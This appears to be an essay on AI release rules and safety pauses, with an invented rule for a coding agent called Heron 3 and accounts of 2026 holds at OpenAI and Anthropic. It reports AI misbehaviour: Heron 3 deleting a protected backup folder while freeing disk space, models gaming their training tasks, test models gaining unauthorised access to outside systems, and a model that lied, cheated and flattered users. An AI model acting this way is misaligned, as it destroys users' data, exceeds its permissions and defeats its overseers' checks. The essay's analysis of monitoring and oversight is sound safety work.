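For a particular launch, companies need rules that are shorter than their frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a full framework might look like for an invented developer, including who is responsible for which risk. The rule below fits on a page. The company and its coding agent, Heron 3, are also invented, and the launch date is the one we counted back from earlier.

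*Release rule for Heron 3. Agreed on 11 January 2027. Planned release: Monday 1 March, 9 a.m.*

1. Evidence. By noon on Friday 26 February, the head of testing files the results of every test on the attached list, all run on the version to be released. A missing or unfinished test counts as a failed one.
2. Triggers. A hold begins if a required test fails, if the model deletes or sends out a protected file in any run, or if a listed tester reports in writing a serious danger that no test covers.
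3. Stopping. The head of testing, the head of security and the release officer on duty can each stop the release alone, with a one-sentence reason.
4. Default. Unless the chief executive has signed an approval by 8 a.m. on launch day, the release does not happen. A trigger cancels an earlier approval.
5. Minimum hold. After a trigger, the release waits at least 72 hours. The hold then continues until the head of testing confirms in writing that the trigger was an error, or that a repaired or restricted version has passed a retest.
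6. Exceptions. Only the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee, acting together, can shorten a hold. They must first hear from the person who reported the trigger. If either cannot be reached, there is no exception.
7. Record. The two who grant an exception write down the time, their reasons and the evidence, and attach any objections in the objectors' own words. The whole board receives this within 24 hours.
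8. Changes and review. No change to this rule applies to this release. Thirty days after the planned date, someone outside the launch team reports on false alarms and on dangers the rule missed.

### A bad result on Saturday afternoon

At 3 p.m. on Saturday 27 February, two days before the launch, a tester is reading the latest batch of runs. In one, a user asked Heron 3 to free some disk space, and it deleted a folder of backups marked as protected. This is the first such failure in 4,000 runs on the final version. The tester phones the release officer, who stops the release at 3:20 p.m. and cancels the automatic publication set for Monday.

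The head of product objects that one failure in 4,000 is a tiny rate, a rival is launching on Tuesday, and 200 customers are flying in for Monday's event. The release officer can answer that after one failure in n runs, the true rate could be as high as about 4.7 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, which is 0.12% for 4,000 runs. If customers give the model a million such tasks a day, it might delete protected files about 250 times a day, and possibly almost 1,200 times. Under the rule, the hold has already begun, so the officer does not have to win this argument on a Saturday evening.

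On Sunday the head of product asks for an exception, and the chief executive is inclined to grant it. The chair of the safety committee asks the tester whether the model could do the same on a customer's live system, and the tester doesn't know. The chair declines to sign, so the hold stands. Without the sixth point of the rule, the chief executive could have approved the launch alone, perhaps without speaking to the tester.

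The 72 hours end at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. By that evening, after two working days, the investigators know what went wrong. The table uses the working times from the earlier schedule and the same cost of $10 million per day of delay.

| What the investigators find | What remains to be done | Earliest release | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test had labelled the wrong folder as protected | The head of testing confirms the error | Wednesday 3 March | $20 million |
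| The fault is real, but engineers can block file deletion | 3 working days to set up and check the block, 2 to decide | Wednesday 10 March | $90 million |
| The fault is real and the model needs repair | 5 working days to repair, 5 to retest, 2 to decide | Friday 19 March | $180 million |

The company can still hold its event on Monday, show customers the older model and tell them it has postponed the new one to investigate a test result. It should not promise a new date before Tuesday evening, because that would create another deadline.

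### Dangers that nobody listed

People can write triggers only for dangers they have thought of, and frontier models keep developing new abilities. On the morning of Challenger's launch, the air temperature was about 36°F, which met the written minimum of 31°F, but the engineers who knew the joint best wanted at least 53°F. A rule can even make things worse if managers treat passing it as proof of safety. OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it needed safeguards beyond its existing framework.

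A rule can allow for this by letting people stop a release for reasons it doesn't list. NASA's weather officers report any hazard they see, even when the conditions meet every written criterion, and the launch director can then hold the countdown. The written danger report in the second point of the Heron rule serves the same purpose. With it, the testers who thought that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off could have started a hold without a measurement.

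This remedy depends on testers being willing to use it. A tester who expects to lose a promotion for stopping a launch will probably stay silent about a vague worry. The company can make silence less likely by publishing internally how often people have stopped a release, including the times they were wrong, and by accepting those mistakes as normal.

### Vague thresholds

Critics can also say that the frameworks' thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to define thresholds, measure them or set up the bodies that would assess models. The condition in Amodei's waiting period, "significantly greater capabilities", has the same problem until someone defines it.

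Some thresholds have to be vague, since nobody can reduce "could help a novice make a biological weapon" to a single score. But a company can still make the procedures for applying them exact. It can set a deadline for the biology report, count a late report as a failure, and name the person who decides whether the model might have crossed the threshold. If that person isn't responsible for the launch and only has to find that the company can't rule out the danger, a vague threshold tends to delay the release rather than allow it.

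Teams can game exact numbers. They can train a model until it just passes a known test, or choose a test setup that gives a low score. So a rule should combine a few exact triggers with at least one that leaves room for judgment.

### The price of false alarms

Holds are expensive when nothing is wrong. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, and told The Register it would not pass the cost on to customers. A false alarm about Heron 3 costs its makers $20 million and may also lose them a customer who had planned around the date.

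Whether this is too much depends on how much a real alarm saves. If Heron's fault is real and releasing Heron with it would cost $2 billion, even the full $180 million repair saves $1.82 billion, enough to pay for 91 false alarms at $20 million each. If the fault would cost only $200 million, the repair saves $20 million, enough for one false alarm. The company therefore shouldn't attach the same 72-hour hold to a trigger for rude answers as to one for deleted files.

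Too many false alarms also do damage that this sum doesn't include, because people stop responding. In hospitals, 72% to 99% of patient-monitor alarms are false, according to *Alarm Fatigue* (2013), a review by Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk, and nurses who hear hundreds in a shift may silence or ignore them. Similarly, a release team that has sat through several needless holds will look for ways around the next one.

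The best remedy is to match the length of the hold to the reliability of the trigger. OpenAI can use a sensitive alarm in its research systems if most pauses are brief and do no harm. A trigger that cancels a public launch should fire less often and be better tested, and the company can test it on past releases first. If it would have stopped eight of the last ten models, and staff still believe all eight were safe, they should find out why before relying on it.

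## Whether the rules hold when they become costly

A company that writes its own rules can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, and Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026. Later in 2026, the two companies held back training runs and a model close to launch. One of those decisions followed from a written rule. Most of the others came after something had gone wrong or because the company's leaders chose to wait.

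### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made no exception for competition. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed," the company wrote. The post-mitigation score rated the risk that remained after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added an exception, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

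OpenAI set conditions in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* for adjusting its rules in response to a rival. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had reserved a similar freedom in October 2024, reasoning that its model would add little to a danger a rival had already created.

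That reasoning depends on how much the two models help with the same attacks. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives a group of attackers a 10% chance of success. If a second unprotected model would help only with the same attacks, their chance stays at 10%. If it gives them an independent 10% chance, their total chance rises to 19%. A company would have to work out which case it was in while its own launch was on hold.

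Fortune named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, among the critics. The clause is weak because the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic could each promise to stay safer than a third developer and still lower their safeguards to just above its level. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

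The condition that OpenAI must announce an adjustment has some value because it gives critics a definite moment to object. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra, although it was under heavy commercial pressure at the time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The February 2026 version removed that promise rather than adding an exception to it. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace.

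Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish regular Risk Reports and safety goals, and try to match or exceed its rivals' precautions. It would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

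Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time the change showed that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic had a fair point that the old promise worked only if tests could show when a model had crossed a threshold, and Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for many of its tests. But Anthropic dropped the promise in the same month that its staff began to use that model widely, just as a pause was becoming more likely. Nobody has shown that one led to the other. The new condition is also easy to escape, because a company that is level with its rivals, or thinks it is, never has to consider a delay.

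### What the companies held back in 2026

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Several of the decisions below followed from that.

| When in 2026 | What the company held back | Main cause | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of Claude Mythos Preview's training | Staff saw the model gaming its training tasks | Three days of training |
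| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks | Flawed tasks were getting past reviewers | About a month without changes |
| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | An incident | Two weeks |
| From 7 August | OpenAI restricted work on Astra | A written rule | Parts of development and release delayed |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held its largest training run | An incident and early results from Astra | Not disclosed |
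| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks | Incidents | Several weeks for those tasks |
| September, until 1 October | OpenAI paused training a second time | A new incident | Up to 11 days, and an abandoned run |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | A launch planned for October |
| From November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | Its leaders' decision | At least six weeks |

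The causes in the table are the best reading of public statements, mostly the companies' own. Public pressure was present in nearly every case from August onwards, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the other causes.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The restriction on Astra comes closest to a rule working as intended. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

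However, OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Because its framework called for a pause in development at the Critical level, a strict reader could say that OpenAI should have stopped all work on it. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be at that level, and that it already knew which controls it wanted.

OpenAI also decided when to end the restriction. On 1 September, it announced in a single post that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Semafor reported that OpenAI would at first limit the model to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. The rule therefore changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but nobody outside the company ever had to agree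 that OpenAI had met the condition for release.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning had a different cause, probably mainly the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but its post that day gave both the incident and Astra's test results as reasons. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its research systems. The later account is better evidence of the cause because it is more specific about the pause.

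OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards but gave no total. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. The pause came at a difficult time for OpenAI. The same article described investors disappointed by the company's growth. Its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, while Anthropic was growing faster.

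More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Lawmakers in Washington were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). This pressure influenced how the companies described their decisions, since OpenAI put the word "pacing" in the title of its announcement. It is impossible to tell whether they would have paused without it.

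### A second pause and a cancelled launch

OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September, after an incident on 20 September, and resumed training on 1 October. Its monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and customer products were not affected. But OpenAI said it would not restart the training run involved and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Abandoning the run meant losing work, though OpenAI did not say how much.

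No published rule required OpenAI to stop training after an incident of this kind, and none determined when it could resume. OpenAI had promised to wait until it was confident in its additional safeguards. It restarted after tightening security and cutting its frontier training off from the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported this about three weeks after the restart. That same week, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. These weaknesses show why OpenAI's own confidence is a poor condition for restarting, though they don't prove that it resumed too early, because no company's systems are free of weaknesses.

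OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra three days after announcing the pause. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reported. Jain did not cite a published threshold. The closest thing to one was OpenAI's promise in 2025, after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, that bad behaviour could block a launch.

Several circumstances made this decision easier than it looked. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had new products to sell (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its president was also due at the White House the next day, where launching a model that ignored instructions would have been awkward to defend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If it replaced GPT-6.1, OpenAI's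 customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the intended October release date.

### Anthropic without its promise

Anthropic continued to hold work back after it dropped its promise to pause. Most of what is known comes from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The most instructive case is the April freeze. The company had been producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them, and models were learning to cheat on the flawed ones. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. Each flagged task had to be fixed before it could return, so colleagues could check whether the condition for restarting had been met.

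Anthropic also admitted that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It suspected that such tasks contributed to the summer's incidents. Even a sensible trigger can fail if the people who receive its warnings are busy and expect them to be wrong.

The August pause is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic was saying that month. According to The Next Web, it had argued that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. By the end of the month, it had disclosed that it paused riskier training tasks for several weeks. Both statements can be true, because the pause covered only part of the training, but anyone who had relied on the first would have misunderstood what was happening inside the company.

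On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to safety and security projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

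The longest announced hold of the year therefore came from a company that no longer had a rule requiring one. Anthropic's supporters can take this as evidence that its leaders care about safety whatever the policy says. But without a rule, those leaders could also decide not to wait, and they may face the next decision when a rival is further ahead.

### Publicity or sacrifice

Many observers doubted that the holds meant much. Gizmodo accused the companies of claiming to support a slowdown while continuing to train and deploy new models. Some of the readers Liu quoted in August called the OpenAI pause marketing. Others asked whether companies might start to cite safety when they paused a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not tell such a pause from a real safety pause. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the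 forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, less than two weeks after the company went public. A single day's rise may have had other causes, so it does not show that the delay was profitable, but it does make it harder to argue that investors always punish a company for waiting.

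Amodei defended six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, and six weeks is between about a ninth and a quarter of that. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks brought more progress than it used to.

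These figures are an upper limit on what Anthropic gave up. It could continue post-training, research and sales while pretraining was on hold, and a six-week delay puts a company behind only if its rivals are not delayed too. Another LessWrong reader, who defended Anthropic, pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn.

The best reply to the suspicion that the pause is fake is that hundreds of employees would know. One reader thought somebody would speak out if Anthropic used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. Moving researchers to security also takes them away from making the next model more capable, a sacrifice that a press release alone doesn't require.

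The holds look real but modest. They show that both companies will give up weeks of work when they have a recent incident to explain or when their main rival is slowing too. None of them tests what a company would do if waiting meant falling permanently behind its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, companies will face harder choices than these. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

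### Publication, law and the size of the fine

A rule is harder for a company to drop once it is public. Critics could object to the changes of 2025 and 2026 because they had the old text for comparison. California's SB 53 strengthens this effect by requiring a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The state can also fine a developer for not following its own framework.

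The law thus makes a voluntary rule enforceable for as long as the company keeps it in place, but leaves the company free to weaken it. The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier worked example, where each day of delay cost $10 million, the maximum fine equals the cost of waiting 2.4 hours. If following the rule meant a longer delay, a company that cared only about money would break it and pay the fine.

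European fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the maximum fine would be about $800 million, or the cost of 80 days of delay in the example. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that the European Commission can also fine a company that refuses to provide a model for evaluation. Companies that signed the code of practice must finish assessing and reducing a model's risks two weeks before they put it on the European market, and may release it only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. The company still makes the first judgment, and nobody has yet seen how readily the Commission will dispute it.

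When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in 2025, it also made a legal commitment to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put decisions about safety and security before financial considerations, Fortune (2025) reported. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, sits on the nonprofit's board and can observe the for-profit board. An attorney general could in principle ask why OpenAI released a model against its safety staff's advice. But such a broad promise would be hard to apply to a particular release, because most launches involve both safety and money and the company will rarely admit that money decided the matter.

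Companies may also want a law that binds their rivals. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, after expanding its own monitoring of this kind in August. If every developer had to pay for monitoring, OpenAI would have less reason to cut back on its own when money was tight.

### Evaluators inside the companies

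Outsiders can judge whether a company followed its rules only if they see more than the company publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate some of the summer's incidents. METR could read records from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

Longer arrangements followed. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require limited redactions in their reports but cannot stop publication. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI reached in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations choose what to publish from work within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them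 to delay publication.

A request to delay publication matters more under a deadline, because a warning that appears a month after a launch cannot affect the decision to launch. The agreements would be stronger if evaluators could tell the board or a regulator about a serious concern at once, whatever happened to the public version.

METR has already used such access to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, drawing on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. People deciding how fast AI should advance need this information, and outsiders could not have worked it out from published test scores.

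The evaluators still cannot stop a launch, and they work inside the companies only if the companies agree. Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of testing Claude Mythos 5.1 without a public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, so that companies cannot remove them when their findings are inconvenient.

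### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company has legitimate reasons to enforce such policies. Details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and an evaluator's agreement normally specifies what staff may share and how.

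The researchers disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the three shared, with whom, and what their instructions were. They may have broken a rule that was unclear, or one that OpenAI enforced more harshly than it would have against people in another department. The effect on colleagues does not depend entirely on who was right. An employee who watched three safety researchers lose their jobs after a dispute involving an outside evaluator may be slower to contact one, especially in the days before a launch, when there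 is no time to ask a lawyer.

California's SB 53 gives such an employee some protection. It forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list. A company can fill this gap by writing down in advance what staff may tell each evaluator without asking permission. It could also have someone other than the employee's managers review any dismissal that involves an evaluator. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors came about a month after the dismissals, and their value will depend partly on whether staff believe they can speak freely to the assessors.

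### The bills before Congress

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members had put forward by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the most advanced systems, as Reason described in November.

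| Proposal | What could stop a release | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A government decision to block the model | Set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The lack of government approval | Put the burden on the company to obtain approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A government decision to block the model | Put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
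| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed warning traits | Pause advanced development and create a federal AI department |

The MONITOR Act differs from the others mainly in its default. If the regulator is short of staff or cannot decide, an advanced model stays unreleased. A slow regulator could therefore hold up a safe and useful model for months, and companies would have good reason to complain.

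The FRONTIER Act's power to block models would be hard to use quickly if no binding standard defines what a model has to pass, because the company could dispute the test as well as the result. The SAFE AI Act would affect a company's daily work the most. Its liability rule would also make companies pay for more of the harm to third parties, giving them a stronger financial reason to test.

Amodei's proposals overlap with all of this. He asked for mandatory testing and a legal power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would bind every covered company to something close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February because it did not want to be the only company keeping it.

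None of the bills is law. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, two lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, and Semafor described it as largely symbolic. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so they would not apply until July 2028 even if the president signed it on 1 January 2027.
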